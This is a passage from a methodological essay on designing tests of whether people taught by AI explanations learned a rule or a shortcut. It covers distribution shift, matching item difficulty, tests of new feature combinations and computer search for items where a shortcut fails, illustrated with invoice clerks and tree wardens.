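There are several measures of how far apart two sets of items are. They can't replace the reference groups, although computing them would be cheaper.

Ratings come closest to what clerks experience. People look at a taught invoice and a probe invoice together and say how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 10. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that people generalise less as items grow less alike, and that the decline is usually exponential. In its simplest form,

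strength of generalisation from one item to another = e^(−distance)

Researchers get the distances from a statistical procedure that places the items as points in a space, with items that people find similar close together. Generalisation falls to 37% of full strength at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3, so most of the loss comes early. If clerks follow this law, the researcher should put several steps close to the taught items.

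Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law with 605,019 judgments of photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some people rated the similarity of two pictures. Others read that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme and said how likely the other animal was to have it too. An exponential curve fitted both kinds of judgment better than a straight line did. But similarity ratings only partly predicted the enzyme judgments, with correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Ratings also take a lot of work to collect, since a set of 120 pictures has 7,140 pairs, and the study collected 71,400 similarity judgments for each set.

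The law also does not settle how far people will carry a rule. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* points out that the law is at its core about how easily people confuse two items, and that reasoning from past cases to future ones is a much harder problem. Erickson and Kruschke's participants, for example, followed a rule even where similarity favoured an exception. People also generalise more narrowly after seeing more examples, as *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) explains, so the same distance could be small for clerks who studied five invoices and large for clerks who studied fifty.

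Text embeddings cost much less than asking people. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The researcher can use these lists to compute the average distance between taught and probe invoices. But this distance may not match what people notice. In Yang and colleagues' model of highlighted images, for instance, a pixel-by-pixel comparison did worse than the other measure of similarity.

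A classifier can also measure distance, by a method that *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) takes from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. The researcher mixes taught and probe items, trains a model to tell which set each item came from, and records its error rate *e* on items left out of the training:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2*e*)

An error of 10% gives a distance of 1.6. An error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives 0, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2. *TMT* (2025) uses this distance to estimate how well an image-analysis system will transfer to a new source of pictures. *Transfer learning to enhance amenorrhea status prediction in cancer and fertility data* (2020) cautions that the distance gives some intuition about how different two datasets are, but not a valid upper limit on a model's error on the new one.

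The distance can be far too high or far too low. If every probe invoice carries next year's date, the classifier can separate the sets perfectly and the distance is 2, even though neither the rule nor the shortcut uses the date. The distance can be too low for the four unseen kinds of invoice described earlier. Suppose half of the invoices in each set are fraudulent and the three genuine kinds are equally common. New accounts, high amounts and urgent wording then occur equally often in both sets. A classifier that adds up evidence from separate features, such as logistic regression, cannot tell the sets apart, so the distance is about 0. A classifier that considers combinations of features would give 2. Clerks who go by urgent wording get all of these unseen invoices wrong, whichever classifier the researcher picked.

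These measures all show how much the items have changed, not whether the shortcut still works. A florist's bill for wedding flowers has little in common with a builder's bill for cement, but if fraudsters in both trades demand payment today, a clerk who looks for urgency will do equally well with either. If a fraudulent invoice says "routine payment" instead of "urgent payment", she will miss the fraud even though only one word has changed.

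Something similar happened with ASVspoof 2019, a collection of recordings for training detectors of fake speech. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) recount in *Harder or Different?* that the length of the silence at the start of a recording was enough to tell real speech from fake almost perfectly. The test recordings included fakes from speech generators absent from the training portion, and the length of the silence distinguished those from real speech too.

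The problem seems to be widespread. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular tests of generalisation don't shift the shortcuts in a way that would do harm, and so don't test what they are meant to test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical support for a stricter condition, that the shortcut's link with the right answer must reverse or weaken enough in the new items. For the invoices, the researcher can check this by counting how often urgent wording matches the verdict at each step.

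### Harder items and different items

The rule group's accuracy fell from 86% at step 2 to 61% at step 3. The clerks may have failed to carry the rule over to scanned letters, or the letters may be hard for anyone to read. Harder items lower accuracy whatever people have learned, so difficulty is the main confound in choosing a shift.

Researchers sometimes treat a problem's difficulty and its distance from the training problems as the same thing. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of language models on logic problems, labels the harder problems "out-of-distribution" and defines the generalisation gap as accuracy on the easier problems minus accuracy on the harder ones. But the models were generally less accurate on harder problems even before the study's training. Some of the gap could therefore remain even if everything the models learned had carried over.

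Müller and colleagues separate the two by training a second detector on the new recordings. The same can be done with clerks, by adding a group that learns the rule and practises on step 3 invoices from the start. Suppose this group scores 66% at step 3. The original rule group's total drop, from 88% at step 1 to 61% at step 3, then splits into

hardness = 88 − 66 = 22 points

difference = 66 − 61 = 5 points

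Most of the drop would come from hardness, so clearer scans would help more than a smaller shift.

In the speech experiments, the split between hardness and difference depended on both the kind of change and the detector. When Müller and colleagues cut recordings from 8 seconds to a quarter of a second, one detector's error rate rose by 33.4 points, 30.4 of them from hardness. Another detector's error rate rose by 25.1 points on the shortened recordings, 16.6 of them from difference. On recordings of public figures collected from the internet, the first detector's error rate rose by 40.6 points, all from difference, because the new recordings were no harder for a detector that had trained on them. *OODBench* (2026) likewise found that the drop in scores varied more across nine vision-language models for hard images than for out-of-distribution images. Reference groups should therefore resemble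 the people in the main study, because what is hard for one group may be easy for another.

A change in difficulty can also be a shift. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), language models trained on easy items didn't improve consistently on hard ones, nor did those trained on hard items improve consistently on easy ones, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. If clerks will face harder invoices at work than in training, the test needs a step with harder invoices. Otherwise the researcher should try to hold difficulty constant.

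A common method is to match the item sets on the accuracy of people who have seen neither the rule nor the explanations. If these people score 60% on ordinary invoices and 55% on probe invoices, the researcher drops some easy items from the ordinary set and some hard ones from the probe set until the averages agree. Psychologists do this when they compare tasks. *Semantic control deficits impair understanding of thematic relationships more than object identity* kept 70 of 116 items so that healthy people were about equally efficient at matching objects by identity and by theme. Patients with a language disorder still did worse at matching by theme, so general difficulty was a less likely explanation. *The Perfect Match!*, a tutorial on such methods, describes a picture-matching task with a social and a non-social version. Researchers had made the two versions equally challenging for non-autistic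 people before giving both to autistic people.

This kind of matching works poorly when untaught people are close to chance, as they were with the AI-written Reddit posts. Untaught people can score 50% on two sets of posts even though one set is much harder for a reader who knows what to look for. Matching can also remove the most informative items. If untaught clerks already distrust urgent wording, they would do badly on invoices where that wording misleads, and the researcher would discard those invoices as too hard.

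Two sets of items can also seem equally hard by chance. In a small sample, a few people's slips can make an item look harder than it is, so a difference between the sets can reappear when new people take the test. The study of matching objects had only ten healthy participants, so the lack of a significant difference between the tasks is weak evidence that they were equally hard. The researcher should confirm a match by testing people whose answers weren't used to choose the items.

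Even well-matched sets are uninformative if they are too easy. If people score 95% without being taught, explanations can add at most 5 points. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* found that patients' impairment looked smaller on tasks where scores were close to the maximum (0.57 standard deviations, against 0.68 on other tasks), though the evidence was only suggestive (p = 0.069).

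The rule group is often the better check on difficulty. It scored 88% and 86% at the first two steps, so the invoices there are about equally hard for someone who knows the rule. Harder invoices are therefore unlikely to explain the shortcut group's fall from 87% to 52%.

### Several steps and a range named in advance

A researcher who uses only one shifted set has to guess the right size for the shift. With only step 1, a good explainer and a bad one would look the same, and with only step 3, both would look poor. Pooling the three steps would hide much of the difference, because the rule group averages 78% and the shortcut group 63%, a gap of 15 points compared with 34 at step 2.

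Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show a related effect in tests of AI models. Averaging results over a mixture of shifted items can hide failures on some of them. Averaging alone can also produce the usual pattern in which models that do better on familiar data do better on shifted data too, which people have taken as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

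With separate steps, the researcher also doesn't have to classify each test item as inside or outside the distribution that people learned from, only to say what changed at each step. *How do we generalize?* (2021) notes that test items don't always fall clearly on one side or the other. If each step adds one change to the last, as in the invoice table, a fall in accuracy between neighbouring steps points to the change that caused it.

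Few studies of people working with AI have varied the distribution. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) did so in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They asked people to predict, with an AI's help, whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and what profession a short biography described. They sorted the items into ten equal bins by the defendant's age or the biography's length, then looked for the cutoff that lowered the AI's accuracy most. In one dataset, defendants aged 25 and over became the familiar group and younger ones the shifted group. The AI's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on the shifted defendants and about 7 points lower on the shifted biographies.

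That procedure suits Liu and colleagues' question of whether people add more to an AI's decisions when the AI faces unfamiliar cases. It wouldn't show whether a shift is the right size for testing what people learned, because people's shortcuts may still work after a split that lowers the AI's accuracy. They also tried five random samples and kept the one with the largest drop in the AI's accuracy, so the drop would probably be smaller on fresh items. A researcher who has ten bins could keep several of them as steps instead of merging them into two groups.

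Before any recipient takes the test, the researcher should write down the explainer's intended range of use, such as typed invoices from any industry. Step 2 lies inside that range and step 3 outside it. Without this record, a developer whose explainer fails at step 2 can call the step unreasonably far, and a critic can keep adding steps until every explainer fails. The researcher should also record which of the dimensions of transfer discussed earlier will vary.

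The reference groups may reveal a problem with the intended range. If the company wants its clerks to judge scanned letters, the rule group's 61% means that knowing the rule isn't enough for the job, and a better explainer of the same rule won't fix that. The company could train clerks to read the letters or give them a tool that extracts the dates. If the shortcut group instead succeeds everywhere in the range, it hardly matters for that use whether clerks have learned the rule or the shortcut.

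### A cheaper version with simulated recipients

Reference groups cost money that could go into the main study, so a researcher with one explainer to test may reasonably hesitate to use them. Part of that cost is avoidable. If a clerk judges purely by urgent wording, the researcher can work out her score at every step from the items alone. This is harder for vague cues, such as the "calibrated" tone in the hints about Reddit posts, because someone has to decide which texts have it.

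Simulated recipients can stand in for the rest. The researcher gives one copy of a language model the rule and another only the shortcut, shows each copy invoices from every step, and records the verdicts. The prompt would have to say that the model may use only the strategy it was given. When Shu and colleagues had a language model make decisions in place of people, they gave it the text and the hint and required a one-word verdict, but they didn't tell it to answer as an ordinary reader would or to ignore what it already knew about AI writing.

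However, models are not good at performing below their ability. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 language models with real students on medical, reading and maths questions. The models' estimates of how hard each question was had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty that students had experienced. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models.

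A simulated rule group could therefore score 88% on the scanned letters on which real clerks' scores fall to 61%, leading the researcher to choose too large a step. A simulated shortcut group could recognise frauds from its own knowledge, making a good step look useless. Averaging over simulated students of several levels improved the estimates of difficulty, from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5, but Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise.

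They tested only plain instructions. A model fitted to people's recorded decisions, such as the simulated recipient of Shu and colleagues, might do better. But that recipient was fitted to decisions about texts from a single source, so its predictions are least reliable on shifted items, where accuracy matters most for calibration.

Simulation is safer for rejecting steps than for approving them. If a model given the rule can't apply it to the scanned letters, clerks probably can't either, and the researcher can drop that step without recruiting anyone. If the model succeeds, a small group of real clerks should still learn the rule and try the largest step the researcher plans to use.

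## Testing new combinations of familiar features

The clerks may have done badly on scanned letters because they had never had to read one. A researcher can rule out this kind of explanation by building every test item from features that people saw during teaching and changing only which features occur together, as in the four unseen kinds of invoice. Failure on such a test is therefore better evidence that people didn't learn how the features bear on the decision, or how to combine them.

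Suppose an explainer helps park wardens decide which trees need a specialist's inspection. The wardens check each tree for a lean, cracks and fungus, and grade each sign as absent, slight or severe, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. Under the rule they are taught, a slight sign is worth one point and a severe sign two, and a tree with four or more points needs an inspection.

### New values, new pairs and new triples

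If none of the trees used in teaching had severe fungus, a tree with severe fungus contains a *new value*, and wardens may fail simply because they don't know how serious it is. If they saw severe leans and severe cracks but never on the same tree, a tree with both contains a *new pair*. A *new triple* is the mildest kind of novelty, where wardens have seen each pair of the tree's three signs together at those grades, but never all three.

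*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) provides a measure of such novelty:

share of new combinations = combinations in the test set but not in the taught set ÷ all combinations in the test set

The researcher calculates it separately for single values, pairs and triples. In a recombination test, the share for single values should be 0%.

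Nine well-chosen trees are enough to show wardens every possible pair.

| Taught trees | Number | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe sign, the other two absent | 3 | 2 | Leave |
| Two slight signs, the third absent | 3 | 2 | Leave |
| Two severe signs and one slight | 3 | 5 | Inspect |

Each row has three trees because the sign whose grade differs from the other two can be the lean, the cracks or the fungus. Every tree contains three pairs of grades (lean with cracks, lean with fungus, and cracks with fungus), so the nine trees contain 27 pairs, which covers every possible pair exactly once. The other 18 kinds of tree are therefore new triples made only of familiar pairs. Fresh trees of the nine taught kinds can serve as ordinary held-out items.

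To test a new pair, the researcher could withhold every tree with both a severe lean and severe cracks. That removes three of the 27 combinations, one for each grade of fungus, and leaves 24 to teach. In the nine-tree set, only one tree has that pair, and it has slight fungus. Dropping it also removes the only examples of severe leans with slight fungus and of severe cracks with slight fungus. Wardens then haven't seen 19 of the 27 combinations. Seven of these contain at least one new pair, and the researcher should score them separately from the other 12.

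A combination can also look new but be equivalent to one already taught. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), AI models learned to carry out sequences of geometric and colour operations. The study set aside 212 pairs of operations for testing, but only 6 produced a transformation that the models had never computed in training. The other 206 matched a trained transformation, some only after a rotation or a change of colours. Similarly, a test tree could be a taught tree with the severities of two signs swapped, such as severe cracks and slight fungus instead of slight cracks and severe fungus. None of the 18 new kinds of tree matches a taught kind in this way.

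A warden could still do fairly well from memory. If he ignores fungus and repeats the verdict he remembers for each pairing of lean and cracks, he gets 13 of the 18 new kinds right, or 72%. A warden who never calls for an inspection gets 61%. The researcher should calculate such baselines before the test, because they can be well above zero. In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, people learned to touch shapes in a certain order and were then given new combinations of the same shapes. They could have produced a correct order half the time by remembering only whether each shape had come early or late in its old sequence.

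### What a person must have learned to pass

In the simplest case, each feature determines a separate part of the answer. If a tree's lean determines how much ground to fence off and its fungus determines which specialist to call, a warden can learn one rule for each feature and apply both to any tree.

The inspection decision is harder because it depends on all three signs. Under an additive rule such as the points rule, wardens have to know how many points each grade is worth and how many are needed for an inspection. A severe lean is worth two points whatever the cracks are like, so wardens can learn about each sign separately. Under a conjunctive rule, they have to know which conditions must hold at the same time.

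The nine taught trees don't show which kind of rule is correct. A warden might conclude that a tree needs an inspection only if all three signs are present, at least slightly. This conjunctive rule gives the same result as the points rule on every taught tree, but not on every new one.

| New trees | Kinds | Points rule | All three signs present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signs, or a single slight one | 4 | Leave | Leave |
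| One sign absent, one slight, one severe | 6 | Leave | Leave |
| Three slight signs | 1 | Leave | Inspect |
| Two severe signs, the third absent | 3 | Inspect | Leave |
| Two slight signs and one severe | 3 | Inspect | Inspect |
| Three severe signs | 1 | Inspect | Inspect |

A warden with the conjunctive reading agrees with the points rule on 14 of the 18 new kinds, so she would score 78% while misunderstanding the rule. Her mistake would show only on the other four kinds. A warden who guesses at random on these has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the points rule on all four, so the researcher should include several different trees of each kind.

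The researcher can find some of these informative trees by treating the verdict as another feature when counting combinations, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) does. In the teaching examples, every tree that lacked a sign was one to leave alone, so a tree that lacks a sign but needs an inspection combines a feature and a verdict that the warden has not seen together. The three kinds of tree with two severe signs and no others do this, and they are the ones that a warden with the conjunctive reading wrongly leaves alone.

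Even a warden who adds up points may have the wrong rule. The trees used in teaching have either two points or five, so a limit of three, four or five points fits all of them. The warden's choice among these limits determines the verdicts on the 13 new kinds of tree with three or four points.

### When the explanation leaves the answer open

Wardens can't be expected to choose the right limit from the taught trees alone, so the explanation has to supply it. More generally, a recombination test is fair to recipients only if the explanations and the taught items together determine the answer to every new combination. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a study of AI models, similarly requires that both the parts and the rule for combining them appeared in training.

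Suppose the explainer writes, "Inspect this tree, because it leans badly, has deep cracks and shows some fungus." That explanation fits both the points rule and a rule that requires all three signs. If a warden then decides not to inspect a tree with a severe lean, severe cracks and no fungus, the error reflects the ambiguous explanation rather than carelessness, and it counts against the explainer for failing to convey the rule. "The signs add up to five points, and four are enough" would have removed the ambiguity, provided the wardens also knew how many points each grade was worth.

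People fill such gaps systematically. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) showed people a striped and spotted egg that changed a stick's length by touching it. For 106 of them, the first three examples showed that the egg multiplied the stick's segments by its number of stripes. In the next three, the egg always had one stripe, and each spot removed a segment. The examples didn't show whether to multiply or subtract first. An egg with two stripes and one spot could therefore change a three-segment stick's length to 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 or 2 × (3 − 1) = 4.

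When asked for the rule, 26 people described multiplying first and one described subtracting first. Another 126 people saw the two sets of examples in the opposite order. Fewer of them (8.7%) described multiplying first, but only five described subtracting first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people tend to join the parts of a rule by adding or subtracting them. They also note that, strictly speaking, no answer to their test items was wrong.

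An ambiguous explanation could therefore appear to work when the taught rule is additive and fail when it isn't, even though it is equally vague in both cases. To find ambiguities before the test, the researcher can ask a few careful readers to work out the answer to each new combination while consulting the explanations and taught items. If their answers differ, the researcher should either add detail to the explanation or report that item separately.

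Group averages can hide this problem. In *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, Conaway and Kurtz (2016) taught people to sort squares that varied in size and shade. In one arrangement, small dark squares belonged to category B, while small light squares and large dark squares belonged to category A. People never saw large light squares during training. They could have learned that any light or large square is an A, including one that is both, or that a square is an A if it is light or large but not both, which would make a large light square a B.

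In three experiments, 9 of 30, 8 of 30 and 14 of 31 people put most of the squares from the missing corner in B, while most of the others chose A. Both groups had learned the taught squares about equally well. In the first experiment, only one person gave a nearly even mix of answers to the nine squares in that corner, so few people seem to have been guessing. Scoring A as correct and reporting one average would have made this split between two consistent readings look like mediocre learning.

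Similarity doesn't explain the split either, because the squares in the missing corner were closer to the taught A squares. In the third experiment, 12 of the 14 people who extended category B did not rate those squares as more similar to the taught B squares. They apparently followed a pattern in the features even where it conflicted with similarity.

### How well people recombine what they have learned

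When the examples do determine the answer, many people can recombine familiar parts after very little teaching. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) asked 30 people to follow instructions in made-up words by arranging coloured circles. If "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles. Another word meant alternating the colours named on either side of it, and a third meant reversing their order. People saw two demonstrations of each of these three words. One colour word appeared only by itself during teaching, but every test instruction included it.

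People produced exactly the right sequence 84.3% of the time when the instructions used one of the three words at a time, and 76.0% of the time when they had to combine them. On an instruction longer than any they had studied, they were right 72.5% of the time. These figures exclude people who missed attention checks or failed the study phase; with everyone included, overall accuracy was 72.0%. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so the experiment shows that people can recombine what they see, but not how much they would remember without the examples.

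In 24.4% of the errors, people had translated each word into one circle, as if no word could act on another. When the instruction called for a reversal, 23.3% of errors kept the original order. A second experiment gave no examples of how to join two instructions, and 93.9% of responses kept the order of the words. People evidently start with assumptions like these, so when a rule violates one, the explanation should make that explicit.

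The choice and order of taught items also matter. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) had people place a figure on a screen according to a coloured shape. In one version, colour determined the position along one axis and shape the position along the other. Five colours and five shapes made 25 combinations. In each of 14 rounds, people practised nine combinations with feedback and then placed the other 16 without feedback.

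Some people practised every shape in one colour and every colour in one shape, so that only one feature changed at a time. Others practised combinations in which both features changed from one to the next. Both groups saw every colour and shape, but 47 of 64 people in the first group placed new combinations better than chance, compared with 21 of 61 in the second. In another experiment, everyone practised the first group's combinations. When people finished with one feature before starting the other, 47 of 58 succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 who practised in random order. The effects were weaker when the two features determined angle and distance from the centre.

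Across both experiments, 72% of the people analysed succeeded, but Dekker and colleagues had excluded 127 of their 605 participants for doing badly in training. If none of those 127 could have recombined the features, the success rate among all participants would be 57%. A model in which people learned one feature before the other best fit the choices of 38% of those analysed. Researchers should therefore score each part of a multi-part answer separately, because otherwise someone who has learned half of the rule would look like someone who has learned nothing.

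Zhao and colleagues also found an order effect with their eggs and sticks. Everyone in this comparison eventually saw the same six examples. People who saw the three simpler examples first matched the intended rule on 44.7% of new items, compared with 22.6% for those who saw the complicated ones first. Many in the second group formed elaborate theories early and kept them. If the explainer chooses which items to show and in what order, the comparison group should see the same sequence without the explanations. Otherwise the researcher could credit the wording with an effect produced by the sequence.

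*Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* (Mi and Summerfield, 2026) extended this work to a single decision based on an additive score. People predicted sun or rain from geometric shapes, each with a hidden weight between −2.5 and 2.5. The sum of the weights determined the chance of each outcome. For example, weights of 2.5, −1.5 and 0.5 added up to 1.5, which made one outcome 82% likely. One group learned about the shapes one at a time before practising with three at once, while the other group always saw three.

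In Mi and Summerfield's second experiment, 83 people practised only 10 of the 20 possible sets of three different shapes, then judged all 20 without feedback. The group that began with single shapes was more accurate, even on the sets nobody had practised, and neither group did significantly worse on unpractised sets than on practised ones. But the group that began with single shapes still needed some practice with three because, as Mi and Summerfield explain, people can't infer from single shapes that the weights add up. An explainer that perfectly describes each sign of a dangerous tree could fail for the same reason if it leaves out how the signs combine.

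Random variation in the feedback may have made answers hard to memorise. In a later experiment, the better prediction was always correct during most of the training, and people became more accurate on practised sets than on unpractised ones. Mi and Summerfield suggest that people may have memorised some sets. An explainer that always gives the same verdict for the same kind of tree could also encourage memorisation, so good results on taught combinations would be a poor guide to results on new ones.

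In all these experiments, people had to infer the rules from examples or feedback. A clear explanation might make new combinations much easier to handle, so the percentages are not forecasts of how well people given AI explanations would do.

### Interactions and exceptions

In Mi and Summerfield's task, a shape had the same weight whatever appeared beside it. Features *interact* when the effect of one depends on another. Mi and Summerfield expect that learning the parts separately may help less in that case, but they didn't test this. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reanalyses the task of Dekker and colleagues. According to that paper, practising related items together helps when a task follows a rule-like structure, and mixing items helps when recombination is difficult or impossible.

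Yes-or-no verdicts can make an additive rule look like an interaction. A severe lean alone doesn't call for an inspection, nor do severe cracks alone, but the two together do. Nothing special happens when they meet, because 2 + 2 simply reaches the limit of four. To look for a real interaction, the researcher can ask specialists to rate the danger of each tree and calculate

interaction = both signs − lean only − cracks only + neither sign

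If the danger rating is 60 with both signs, 20 and 25 with each sign alone, and 10 with neither, the interaction is 60 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 25. Together, the two signs raise the rating by 25 points more than the sum of their separate effects. With an additive score, the interaction would be zero.

People can still recombine features that interact if they know how the interaction works. In *Neural traces of composite tasks in complex task representation*, 40 people learned six simple tasks, judging in each whether a certain feature appeared in a picture. They then practised pairs of these tasks, answering whether exactly one of the two features was present, and later faced new pairs. The answer depends on both features, but the same method works for every pair, so this is a fair test of recombination, with a chance level of 50%.

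An exception is different because the general rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose specialists know that a severe lean is harmless in a tree without cracks, because the tree has probably grown that way. Such a tree should be left even if severe fungus brings its total to four points. Wardens can't learn this exception from the nine taught trees. The only one with a severe lean and no cracks also has no fungus, so it would be left under the points rule anyway.

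The new tree, like the invoices that suppliers had confirmed by telephone, is a fair test only if the explanations state the exception. If they don't, the researcher should leave the tree out of the accuracy score but can still use it to see which rule people follow.

A warden who knows the points rule but not the exception gets 17 of the 18 new kinds right (94%), so exceptions need their own score here too. Before the test, the researcher should sort the combinations into those that follow the general rule, those that depend on an interaction or exception stated in the explanations, and those that nobody could have worked out.

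A warden can get the exception right without knowing anything about harmless leans. If she thinks that all three signs must be present, she will leave the tree with a severe lean, severe fungus and no cracks, which is correct. But she will also leave the other two kinds of tree with two severe signs and nothing else, which still need an inspection. Only wardens who leave the first tree and call for an inspection of the other two have shown that they know both the rule and its exception.

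## Searching for items on which a taught shortcut fails

The points rule for trees covers only 27 kinds of tree, so a researcher can list them all and see where a misreading would lead to a wrong decision. Real invoices differ in far more ways, and clerks may have learned a shortcut that nobody thought of. The researcher can instead use a computer to search thousands of invoices for those that the clerks are likely to get wrong but someone who knew the rule would get right.

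Around 2019 and 2020, machine-learning researchers built many test sets for language models from sentences on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Psychologists also use computers to choose test items, usually to find out which of several theories best describes people. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a study in which experts in economics and the behavioural sciences were asked to design a game for which rival theories would predict different behaviour. Their design was more expensive and less informative than the one a computer found.

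### From recorded decisions to a list of items

For the invoices, the search could go as follows.

1. Teach a group of clerks with the explanations, take the explanations away, and record the clerks' verdicts on a varied set of new invoices. Fit a model that predicts how likely these clerks are to judge a given invoice correctly.
2. Write a second model for people who know the rule. It should allow for slips, which the researcher can estimate from clerks who were told the rule directly.
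3. Score every invoice in a large pool by how strongly the two models disagree about it.
4. Discard high-scoring invoices that are unrealistic or whose correct verdict is open to dispute.
5. Test the remaining invoices on new clerks, including some who never read the explanations.

The verdicts in step 1 must come from an unaided test. Shu and colleagues' simulated recipient wouldn't be suitable, because it predicts what people decide while hints are on the screen. The verdicts must also cover some invoices on which the rule and likely shortcuts disagree, because otherwise a model of the rule and a model of a shortcut would fit the verdicts equally well. A researcher who already suspects a particular shortcut can write a model of it by hand instead of fitting one.

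The test is worth simulating before recruiting anyone for step 5, as *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends. The researcher generates verdicts from each model on the chosen invoices and checks that the analysis can identify which model produced them. If the analysis fails on these simulated clerks, the real test would probably waste money.

### Scoring items by disagreement

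Let *p* be the chance that someone who uses the rule judges an invoice correctly, and *q* the chance that someone who uses the shortcut does. The score is the *expected log-likelihood ratio*, which measures how much evidence for the rule one verdict from a rule user provides on average:

score = *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about 2.7. The table gives the scores of three fraudulent invoices when the shortcut is to reject anything that sounds urgent.

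| Fraudulent invoice | Correct with the rule (*p*) | Correct with the shortcut (*q*) | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Calm wording | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.40 |
| Calm wording, account's opening date blurred | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The urgent invoice is nearly useless for telling the two kinds of clerk apart because both usually reject it. On the calm, legible invoice, a rule user is six times as likely as a shortcut user to give the correct verdict, so a correct verdict adds ln 6 = 1.79 nats of evidence for the rule. A wrong verdict is 8.5 times as likely from a shortcut user, so it subtracts ln 8.5 = 2.14 nats. Rule users give the correct verdict 90% of the time, so each of their verdicts on this invoice adds an average of 0.90 × 1.79 − 0.10 × 2.14 = 1.40 nats.

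A correct verdict on the blurred invoice is even stronger evidence, since a rule user is eleven times as likely as a shortcut user to reach it. But rule users reach it only 55% of the time, and when they fail, they look like shortcut users, which lowers the average to 0.98.

The blurred invoice is at a greater disadvantage when the clerk uses the shortcut, which is the case the researcher hopes to detect. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula gives the average evidence for the shortcut from such a clerk's verdict, 1.55 nats for the legible invoice and 0.59 for the blurred one. Verdicts that are 20 times as likely under the shortcut as under the rule provide 3.0 nats of evidence. Because evidence from independent verdicts adds up, reaching that total with a shortcut user takes about two calm, legible invoices, five blurred ones or 145 urgent ones.

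The formula is very sensitive to overconfident models. If the fitted model gave clerks a 0.1% rather than a 5% chance of judging the blurred invoice correctly, the score would rise from 0.98 to 3.11 and the invoice would move to the top of the list. The researcher should therefore check the predicted chances against actual verdicts, and could limit the predictions to between, say, 2% and 98%.

Other scores are less sensitive to this problem. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) created images that two image-recognition programs would classify differently. Each program gave a probability to its own answer, and an image's score was roughly the lower of the two probabilities. The equivalent for invoices is the lower of the rule user's chance of being right and the shortcut user's chance of being wrong. That gives 0.10 for the urgent invoice, 0.85 for the calm one and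 0.55 for the blurred one. Golan and colleagues treated a score of 0.75 as high enough, so only the calm, legible invoice would qualify.

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, chose test conditions by how much the result would reduce uncertainty about which model is correct. Their measure can compare three or more models at once, which is useful if there are several candidate shortcuts. It also doesn't assume that people use the rule. If the two models of the clerks are equally likely beforehand, the calm invoice scores 0.32 nats, the blurred one 0.17 and the urgent one less than 0.01. All three measures rank these invoices in the same order.

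### Do the predicted weaknesses appear in people?

A model fitted to some people's choices can be used to find weaknesses in how others choose. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to the recorded choices of 484 people who had repeatedly picked one of two squares, hoping for a reward each time. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to schedule the rewards so that the network would favour one of the squares, the target. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target more often. When the adversary scheduled rewards for 157 new people, they picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

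In another of their experiments, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. They made an average of 9.5 errors in 350 trials when the rare symbols came at random, and 11.7 when an adversary arranged the order. The difference is small, but the adversary changed only the order of the symbols.

The search needs a model of the people whose decisions are being tested. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of on people's choices. In a simulation with the network fitted to people, that adversary raised the target option's share of choices to only 58.1%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed to mislead programs affected people far less. Invoices that fool a language model playing the clerk may therefore be easy for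 real clerks.

Even a model fitted to people can be unreliable on unusual items. The adversary trained on people's choices achieved 76.4% in simulation and 70% with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can lead the model into situations unlike any in the recorded data, where its predictions are poor. They propose collecting decisions in those situations, refitting the model and searching again.

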